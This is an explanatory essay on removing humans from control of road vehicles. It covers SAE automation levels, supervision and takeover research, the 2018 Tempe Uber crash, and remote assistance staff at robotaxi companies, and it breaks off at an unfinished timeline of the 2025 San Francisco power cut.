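# Should humans be removed from the control of road vehicles and traffic?

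## What removing the human from control can mean

For most of the car's history, one person on board steered, braked and was responsible for the result. Automated driving moves some or all of that work to software and sensors, with help from remote staff in some services. By late 2026, people in several American cities, Shenzhen and Dubai could take a ride with nobody in the driver's seat. Two American companies, Zoox and Tesla, were running cars with no steering wheel or pedals.

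"Removing the human from control" can describe several arrangements. For example, a commuter may stop watching the road but still be able to take the wheel. A passenger in a car with no steering wheel may still choose the destination. People in a control room may also keep setting the traffic lights, whoever is in the car. Whether humans should give up control depends a good deal on the arrangement.

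### The driving task and the SAE levels

Engineers take most of their vocabulary from J3016, a standard last revised in 2021 by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard's core terms. The driving task includes steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and using the vehicle's lights or horn to make it noticeable. It does not include choosing a destination or route.

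A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the roads, weather, speeds and times for which its designers built it. When a vehicle cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. The usual example is a car on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, but a car stopped in a live lane may also qualify, so the condition may be less safe than it sounds.

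The standard grades systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much of the driving task they perform on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not count toward a system's level because it acts only for a moment.

The differences appear on a trip where a commuter joins a motorway in dry weather, travels forty kilometres, and then reaches roadworks where cones direct traffic into a temporary lane. In this example, the designers of the Level 3 and Level 4 systems excluded roadworks from the operating conditions.

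| Level | On the open motorway | At the roadworks | If the person on board does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does everything | The person drives through | The car drifts out of its lane |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed, and the person does the rest | The person drives through | A crash is likely |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the person watches the road | The person must notice the cones and take over, perhaps with no warning | The car may drive into the cones |
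| 3 | The system performs the whole driving task, and the person may look away but must stay ready | The system requests a takeover and the person drives | The car may slow and stop, but the level does not guarantee it |
| 4 | The system performs the whole driving task, and the person may sleep | The system brings the car to a minimal risk condition | The car still stops by itself |
| 5 | The system performs the whole driving task | The system drives through | The trip continues |

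The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the person's job the most. At Level 2 (partial automation), the person may be able to take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. In the standard, "automated driving system" refers to Level 3 and above, while the confusingly similar "driving automation system" covers everything from Level 1 up. Product names add to the confusion. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is partial automation, so a person must watch the road throughout. According to O'Malley (2026) in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*, Dutch regulators approved it earlier in 2026, which opened nine European countries to it.

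A Level 3 system relies on a human to take over when it can't continue driving safely. A Level 4 system must deal with those situations without a human, so Level 4 is the lowest level at which the driver's seat can sensibly be empty. A Level 5 system is not limited to particular areas or conditions. Every robotaxi service running in 2026 keeps to limited areas, so none is Level 5.

A regulator can also restrict where a car may drive without a human. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (СЕГА, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, then suspended paid freeway rides in every market that had them. It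 kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the same model of car was supervised there but driverless on city streets.

The levels classify a system by what its designers intend it to do, and don't record whether anyone is in the vehicle or where they sit. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver can count as Level 4. An empty car may also have a driver. Shi and colleagues describe "continuous remote driving", in which no automated system is active and a distant human drives the entire trip over a data link. "Driverless" can therefore mean that nobody is on board or that nobody is driving, and either can be true without the other.

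### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary deals with the human's part directly. A human is *in* the loop when the system cannot act, or cannot continue, without a human decision. A robotaxi that halts before an obstruction and waits for a distant employee to approve a way round it has a human in the loop for as long as it waits. (This is remote assistance: the employee gives permission and the car does the driving.)

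A human is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. In September 2026, Uber began offering rides of this kind in London, in cars that run on software from the British company Wayve. Eastern Eye's *Uber’s robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* describes the first ride with a British journalist. The car was pulling away on a narrow side road when the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded, and the safety driver took control for a few seconds. Wayve later said it was confident its system would have coped. Wayve may be right, but because the driver took over, nobody could see what the software would have done next. This makes it hard to judge the value of a watching human from any single intervention.

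A human is *out* of the loop when the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo now lets passengers aged 13 to 17 travel without an adult in eight American areas, and that its rules forbid riders to touch the controls. These teenagers can reach the steering wheel but are out of the loop because of the rule, whereas a passenger in a Tesla Cybercab is out of the loop because the car has no wheel.

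Control of a vehicle has layers, so none of these labels fits the whole vehicle. In a Waymo ride across San Francisco, software steers and brakes, and humans are out of the loop. Software normally picks the manoeuvres too, but a remote employee may come into the loop if the car gets stuck. The passenger chooses the destination, and the software chooses the streets. People control the fleet. Waymo's managers decide where the service runs, and in November they took every paid ride off the freeways at once. Public authorities run the traffic signals. They also had officers in highway patrol cars controlling traffic when one Waymo failed to comply and tried to pass them.

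Someone who buys a driverless car may give up some control over where it goes, as well as the steering. Tesla began taking orders for the Cybercab from invited private buyers on 13 November 2026, with first deliveries planned for December. Owners will be able to use the car only inside Tesla's service areas and only while they pay a monthly subscription, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026).

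The layers also differ in how much time they leave for a decision. A steering correction has to come within a fraction of a second, while a change of route can wait a minute and a decision to withdraw from freeways can take days. This complicates the common approach of allotting human authority by risk. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose three levels: software may decide routine matters alone, needs human supervision for moderate risks, and should only support a human decision where the risk is high. Steering at motorway speed is high-risk but too fast for a human to approve each action. Liu and Xu also observe that autonomous systems can outpace human reactions. For road vehicles, the workable version of their principle probably puts the human decision at a higher layer, where people set the operating conditions and decide whether the service should run at all.

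### Four proposals

In public, people arguing about driverless cars tend to confuse four proposals: ending the duty to supervise the car, removing the means to take over, forbidding people to drive, and taking human operators out of traffic management. Someone can accept any one and reject the next.

Ending the duty to supervise means that nobody on board has to watch the road. Waymo's riders already have no such duty, but the cars still have steering wheels and pedals. When driverless freeway rides stopped in November, these controls meant the company could put a specialist in the driver's seat and continue testing. Someone who welcomes the end of supervision may still want the controls to stay for this reason.

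Removing the means to take over goes further, because changing the rules would not restore controls that a car was built without. It presupposes the end of supervision on board, since a passenger without a brake can hardly have a duty to use it, but it requires no limit on other people's driving. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Zoox, which Amazon owns, won the first American exemption to charge for rides in a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel. Its cars share the streets of Las Vegas with ordinary drivers, whose licences the exemption does not affect.

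A ban on human driving restricts what people may do, and it doesn't require either kind of hardware change. A city could ban manual driving in its centre, for example, and still let residents keep cars with steering wheels to drive elsewhere. If a water main burst, control room staff would still close the street, change the signals and reroute the automated cars. Supporters of the ban would have no reason to dismiss those staff, and might well want more of them.

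A city could remove the human operators who manage traffic on its road network while every car still had a human driver. Traffic lights that adjust their timings to the queues with nobody watching are a small example. Extending this to a whole city raises questions about breakdowns and priorities, but it does not bring a ban on human driving any closer.

The four also need different evidence. O'Malley's main argument for a faster rollout in Britain is that automated cars crash less often than human drivers. If that is true, it supports letting robotaxis onto the road. A ban on human driving would also require showing that the remaining human drivers impose a risk others need not accept, and that no milder measure would deal with it. The case for removing the steering wheel depends on what happens when the system fails and whether a person on board could help.

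### Deployment in late 2026

Waymo, the clear leader in the United States, gives rides with no human driver on board. Infobae reported on 3 December 2026 that the company was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and relayed a report that the company wanted 8,000 by the end of the year. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses firmer state data and counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger, so removing the driver can also mean that the car travels empty.

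Tesla's position is harder to read because registrations and distance driven give different pictures. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas, 773 of them Cybercabs, against 1,321 Waymos. In early October there were roughly 319 Cybercabs, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys*. Both outlets caution that the register shows which cars are authorised, not which are carrying riders. In September, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'* compared Tesla's million unsupervised miles with a Waymo lead of 200 million. Tesla's robotaxis run without a supervisor in Texas and Florida but still carry one in the San Francisco Bay Area, International Business Times reports. Public Cybercab rides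 began in Austin in September and reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, is much smaller. In September it had about 100 robotaxis in four American cities and charged for rides only in Las Vegas, according to Cadena 3's *Zoox, la compañía de Amazon, eliminará su límite de 100 robotaxis*. The exemption would allow it up to 2,500 new vehicles a year for two years. By November Zoox had carried more than a million riders, according to Canyon News' *Zoox Launches First Robotaxi Rides In Santa Monica*, but the new Santa Monica rides were open only to employees and their friends and families.

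Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October. Baidu (2026) reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the third quarter and more than 390 million in total by 31 October. It describes its operations in Shenzhen and Dubai as fully driverless, but its totals for "autonomous kilometres" do not separate trips with a safety operator from trips without one.

Uber and Wayve started a robotaxi service in London in September with 15 cars, each with a safety driver who can take control. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) reported that Waymo was testing in the city without passengers and Baidu was at an early stage of testing. The safety driver is a legal requirement as well as a precaution, because the Uber cars operate under private hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first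 robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). In May, Britain had opened a separate permit route for services without a human driver, but the Uber service did not use it.

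## Can a person supervise a car that drives itself?

The safety drivers in Uber's London cars have much the same job as a commuter using partial automation. They watch the system drive and act if it goes wrong. Researchers have argued for more than forty years that this kind of supervision is harder than doing the task by hand, though it looks easier. They first made this argument about factories and cockpits, well before cars could steer themselves.

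### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the problem, is about chemical plants and similar industries. It starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the tasks that were too hard to automate, whether or not people are good at them.

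Automation also takes away the practice that those leftover tasks require. A skilled plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skill fades without use, especially the timing and size of corrections, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. Takeovers also tend to come when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. For example, a commuter whose car has steered itself all year may have to take over on a wet bend with a lane closed.

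Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge notes that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She reports a concern that the people monitoring automated processes in her day relied on skills they had gained as manual operators, which their successors would lack. Most people who now supervise cars also learned by driving them, so current evidence may overstate how well people will supervise cars in 2040.

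An operator also needs to know what is happening now. Some manual operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver who looks up from a phone may have two seconds to find out what is in the next lane.

Attention is the best-known part of the argument. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance from 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect the rare events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

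Even an alert person has trouble checking a system that is faster and more accurate than they are. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and the company may have installed the system because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She adds, as a final irony, that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely intervene. Private buyers of partly automated cars generally get no such training.

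Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and contains no experiment of its own. Its findings may also apply differently to driving, because a driver has moving traffic to watch and usually years of practice, while a plant operator may have minutes to think. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge advises building a reliable automatic response, or not building the process at all if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In cars, such a response would be close to Level 4 automation, where the vehicle must stop safely by itself.

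### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have tested part of this argument by measuring takeover time. This is the time from the takeover request, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitor the system until it prompted them to take control. The study looked at planned handovers, such as those before leaving a motorway, rather than emergencies. At a simulated 70 mph, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should allow for this whole range, because a handover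 designed around the average driver gives slower drivers too little time.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the largest synthesis here, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. They compared conditions within each study, looked for correlations across studies, and combined the two approaches in one model. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when they could hear or feel the request to take over. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were also faster. Age had no consistent effect.

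At 110 km/h a car covers about 30.6 metres a second. The table converts some of the published times to distances, assuming the speed stays constant.

| Situation | Takeover time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a conspicuous red stop sign (mean, one experiment) | 0.87 s | 27 m |
| Fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator | 1.9 s | 58 m |
| Mean of 87 takeover times in Eriksson and Stanton's literature review | 2.96 s | 90 m |
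| Handover with a 60-second countdown (mean, one experiment) | 19.8 s | 605 m |
| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator | 25.7 s | 785 m |

A Level 3 system should keep driving while the human gets ready to take over, so these distances are roughly how far ahead it must detect that it will need help. With partial automation, the driver may get no request to take over. They then have only the distance to the hazard, minus however far the car travels before they notice it.

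A driver who took over slowly may have been able to do it faster. The slow drivers had no reason to hurry, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Extra time may even improve the takeover. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review of eleven studies in which drivers with more time available took over more slowly but better. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, attributes the same pattern to the 129-study analysis itself. However, Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on that analysis, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it covered only the time taken, not the quality of the takeover.

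Martens and Zhang also warn that the pooled figures are means, and that collisions come from the outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a slow average also had a wide spread, so the slowest takeovers get even slower as the average rises. The figures also call for caution because a previous takeover helps, and a participant may have had one minutes earlier while a commuter may have gone months without one. Another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, lists silent failures among the main influences on takeover time, and fatigue and alcohol among the influences on how well people drive afterwards.

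### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, which was meant to handle the whole route. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if needed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras.

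| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
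| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
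| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and could not detect that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The operator was supposed to intervene during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

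The NTSB thinks an attentive driver would likely have prevented the crash. It calculates that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The lower figure counts from the moment the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, when a driver would naturally have been scanning the straight road ahead. Maximum braking begun within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car short of her. The fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator also needed 1.9 seconds to take control, although those drivers were under no pressure and Uber's rules had operators hover their hands and foot over the controls. The operator probably could have prevented the crash, but with little time to spare.

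The woman supervising the car was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. Prosecutors later charged her. The half-hour vigilance limit does not explain her inattention, since she had placed the phone there before setting off, and the case could be read as ordinary misconduct that reveals little about supervision in general.

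The NTSB nevertheless calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The company had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, it had begun testing with one operator in each car instead of two.

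Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated twenty versions of the woman's movements with this braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in seventeen and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. An ordinary safety feature that needed no human attention might have saved her, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

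### Partial automation on ordinary roads

The Tempe crash involved a paid operator in an experimental car. Private drivers using partial automation have a similar task, but no one supervising them. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes involving such systems, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. Crash investigations begin with failures, so they don't show how often drivers step in successfully.

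Insurance data are better for that purpose. In July 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and its sister institute reported little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by simpler features such as automatic emergency braking. Claims records can show that a car had the system, but generally not whether the driver was using it. The lack of a clear benefit could mean that steering assistance prevents few crashes, that drivers seldom turn it on, or that inattention cancels the gain, but under any of these explanations supervised automation remains unproven as a safety measure.

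In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports of cars running red lights and driving against traffic with the system on. The agency asked, among other things, whether drivers had warning of these manoeuvres and time to respond. Such investigations start from complaints and incident reports, so they can expose a defect without showing whether supervised Teslas crash more than other cars.

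### Can better design keep the driver ready?

Engineers reasonably reply that much of this evidence comes from badly designed supervision. They point out that a car can monitor its driver, give clear warnings and keep the driver involved in the steering.

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that send an alert, and a report to a supervisor, when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It also put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. The NTSB says that the monitoring and the second operator begin to address the earlier failures of oversight, but it gives no data on whether operators then caught more errors. Private cars have the camera but no second operator or supervisor. When the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems in March 2024, it judged one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.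 Those results are a reason to demand better monitoring, and they also mean that many drivers have used systems without it.

A camera can detect where someone is looking more easily than whether they understand what they see. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem with operators who had to keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. But gaze monitoring would probably have caught the Tempe operator looking away repeatedly. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

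Better warnings are more clearly worth having, as the pooled takeover studies suggest, but they can help only if the system detects early enough that the driver needs to take over. Zhang and colleagues describe one review that concluded less than seven seconds was insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that concluded ten seconds was adequate. At 110 km/h, a car travels 306 metres in ten seconds. The longest-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, less than six seconds at that speed. Newer sensors may have a longer range, but a long warning is much more feasible for a motorway exit already on the map than for an object in the lane. If the car misinterprets the road and doesn't detect the error, it gives no warning.

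George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures of this kind in a simulator experiment, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*. Meaningful human control requires, roughly, that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that a suitable person be answerable for what it does. Twenty-four drivers overtook slower traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, with control of the steering wheel but not the pedals. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would hit the rider unless the driver intervened.

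The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the system both apply force to the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the system steers until the driver pushes hard enough, then stops steering until about a second after the driver lets go. Shared control led to faster reactions, lower peak steering force and more time left before a collision. The reaction times are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used a different measure of the driver's response in each mode. The extra time before a collision is better evidence that keeping a driver's hands involved helps.

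The drivers reported feeling more in control in trials where they reacted more slowly, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If this result holds up, asking people whether they feel in control is a poor way to check whether they are. Drivers also felt less understood by the car when they and the system pushed the wheel in opposing directions.

The participants were all between 23 and 36, and George and colleagues present the results as preliminary. Each person drove for about 14 minutes in total, knew that the system might fail and met a failure in every automated trial. The experiment shows that design affects how people correct an error they are expecting. It did not test the hardest part of supervision, which is staying ready for an error when a commuter may go a year without one.

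### What an override is worth

Suppose that supervision works some of the time. Whether a car is safer with a human who can override it then depends on three quantities. One is the chance, *f*, that the system fails in a way that would cause a crash. Another is the chance, *r*, that the human rescues the situation when it does. Against these stands *w*, the chance that the human wrongly overrides a system that was coping and causes a crash. For each traffic situation:

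**Value of the override = (*f* × *r*) − *w***

In an example with invented numbers, the system fails in 1 of 100,000 situations, the human rescues 30 percent of those failures, and the human causes a crash by overriding the system in 1 of 1,000,000 situations. Over ten million situations, the system fails 100 times. The human prevents 30 crashes and causes 10, so allowing overrides prevents 20 crashes on balance.

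If the software fails a tenth as often and the human performs as before, there are 10 failures and 3 rescues, but still 10 harmful overrides, so the override adds a net 7 crashes. With these numbers, the override goes from preventing crashes overall to adding them when the system's failure rate drops below one in 300,000 situations, the point where *f* equals *w* divided by *r*.

| Invented case, per ten million situations | Failures | Rescues | Harmful overrides | Net crashes prevented |
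|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Failures fall tenfold | 10 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| Failures fall tenfold, and rescues drop to 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Failures and harmful overrides both fall tenfold | 10 | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Bainbridge's argument suggests the third case, in which the human gets worse at rescuing as failures become rarer. The NTSB also cites laboratory evidence that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The fourth case is a serious objection to the sign change. People who trust a system may stop interfering with it, so harmful overrides could fall along with failures, and the result depends on which falls faster.

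Crashes also differ in severity. If rescues mostly prevent deaths and mistaken overrides mostly cause minor damage, 3 rescues may outweigh 10 mistaken overrides. A negative value for the override does not mean the software is bad. In the second case the car has 17 crashes with the human and 10 without, compared with 80 and 100 at the start, so improving the software changes the number of crashes far more than the override does.

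Simulator studies measure parts of *r*, such as how fast people respond and how close they come to a collision. The drivers in these studies expect failures, so the results are probably too favourable for ordinary roads. In experiments like the one by George and colleagues, the researchers set *f* themselves, so the experiments don't measure it. On the road, when a person takes over, we can't see whether the system would have failed, as happened when the safety driver in London took control beside the parked van.

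The evidence on *w* is even thinner. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. The takeover may have prevented a worse crash, and we can't calculate a rate from one case without a count of all takeovers. None of these studies measures all three quantities for the same system on public roads.

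A company could replay its takeovers in simulation to estimate what the software would have done if no one had taken over. The estimate would depend on how other road users move in the simulation. In Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash, the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed in all twenty versions, but a real pedestrian might stop, turn back or run.

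## Remote staff who help driverless cars

Companies that run robotaxis without a driver on board keep staff in distant offices to help the cars. Waymo's remote staff respond when a car sends them a question. This avoids some of the problems with safety drivers, who have to watch the road for hours in case something goes wrong. Errors that a car doesn't detect remain a problem, because it won't send a question about them.

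### Monitoring, assisting and driving from a distance

The types of remote operation differ in whether the vehicle or a distant person drives. In remote monitoring, the vehicle drives while the person observes data from it, such as its location or whether its doors are shut. In remote assistance, the vehicle drives and the person advises. In remote driving, the person drives. Shi and colleagues also describe "remote intervention", in which the person orders a safe stop, switches the system off or sounds the horn, but doesn't drive.

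Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, compare remote assistance with remote driving for an automated lorry that mostly uses motorways. A remote driver can take over before the lorry reaches roadworks and steer it through them. A remote assistant has to wait until the lorry has stopped, possibly in the way of other traffic, and can then guide it with waypoints or tell it what a temporary sign means. But remote driving needs a fast, stable connection, so patchy coverage would limit it to separate stretches of a route. Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving, and this is a reason for some caution about the paper's preference for it at roadworks.

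Robotaxi companies have mostly chosen assistance rather than remote driving. Hans and Walter think one reason is that assistance is easier to build, because the human's answer replaces one piece of the software's perception and the rest of the system works as before. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, has ruled out remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told a US senator that the company's remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and that a lorry that gets no answer should pull off the road by itself.

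### One request, from doubt to decision

In its letter to the senator, Waymo described a car that requested help getting back into traffic. A remote assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. Waymo's system sends each request to an available assistant certified for that kind of question. Afterwards, the assistant returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car.

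Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and a person presumably spends most of that time looking and deciding. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Some requests are therefore only double checks. The SAE definition of remote assistance is narrower because it covers only situations that the system "cannot manage".

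For other requests, the car waits until someone answers. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going.

### Why delay limits remote driving

A remote driver sees the road late because the video takes time to arrive, and the driver's command then takes time to reach the car. The table gives the distance a car covers during the delay at three speeds. The lowest is the fastest that Tesla lets its remote operators drive.

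| Speed | Delay of 100 ms | Delay of 250 ms | Delay of 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h (10 mph) | 0.4 m | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 m | 3.5 m | 6.9 m |
| 110 km/h | 3.1 m | 7.6 m | 15.3 m |

The delays in the two directions add up. Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported about 300 milliseconds from the car to its office and 80 milliseconds back, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Motional doesn't drive its cars remotely, but if it did, a car at 50 km/h would travel more than five metres during those 380 milliseconds, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that gives a maximum delay for remote assistance.

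The dispute over Waymo's staff in the Philippines is partly about delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, but argues that the network matters more than the distance, since its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the higher figure for the overseas staff undermines this argument. An extra tenth of a second would matter to a remote driver but makes little difference to an assistant who takes several seconds to answer a question. The stronger objections to overseas staff therefore concern their training and the laws that apply to them.

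### What the companies told the Senate

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of its assistants work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

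Waymo then said in its letter and in a public statement, *Advice, not control* (2026), that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of its assistants were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in two Philippine cities. A specialist team based only in the United States dealt with collisions, police and towing.

These figures show the most help the cars could be getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week, so even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend an average of only 1.8 minutes on each ride. Remote staff therefore can't be secretly driving the cars for most of the trip. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* makes a similar point, and contrasts Waymo's ratio with a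 Chinese rule, since loosened, of roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles. Waymo's staff would still have time to answer a one-minute question on every ride.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars request remote help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said only that requests per mile had fallen. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026. This means its software has improved at handling these obstacles relative to other tasks, but the total number of requests could have risen or fallen.

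Tesla gives its remote staff more power than the other six companies do. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets staff move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it. The staff all work in Texas and California.

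Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a fast lane. Waymo had used the tool only in training. At such low speeds, the practical difference between advice and control is fairly small.

The companies also set different working hours for the staff. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence and learn the road rules of the places they serve, but Markey's office wants remote staff to hold an American licence. Politicians in both parties are uneasy about overseas staff. The Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026), a Republican, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate them.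 In March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the federal vehicle safety regulator to investigate remote assistance in general, and said he was working on a bill to regulate it.

### The San Francisco power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes.

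The timeline combines the two filings that give the fullest record. Both went to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) submitted one, and San Francisco's transport agency submitted the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

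| Time | Event |
|---|---|
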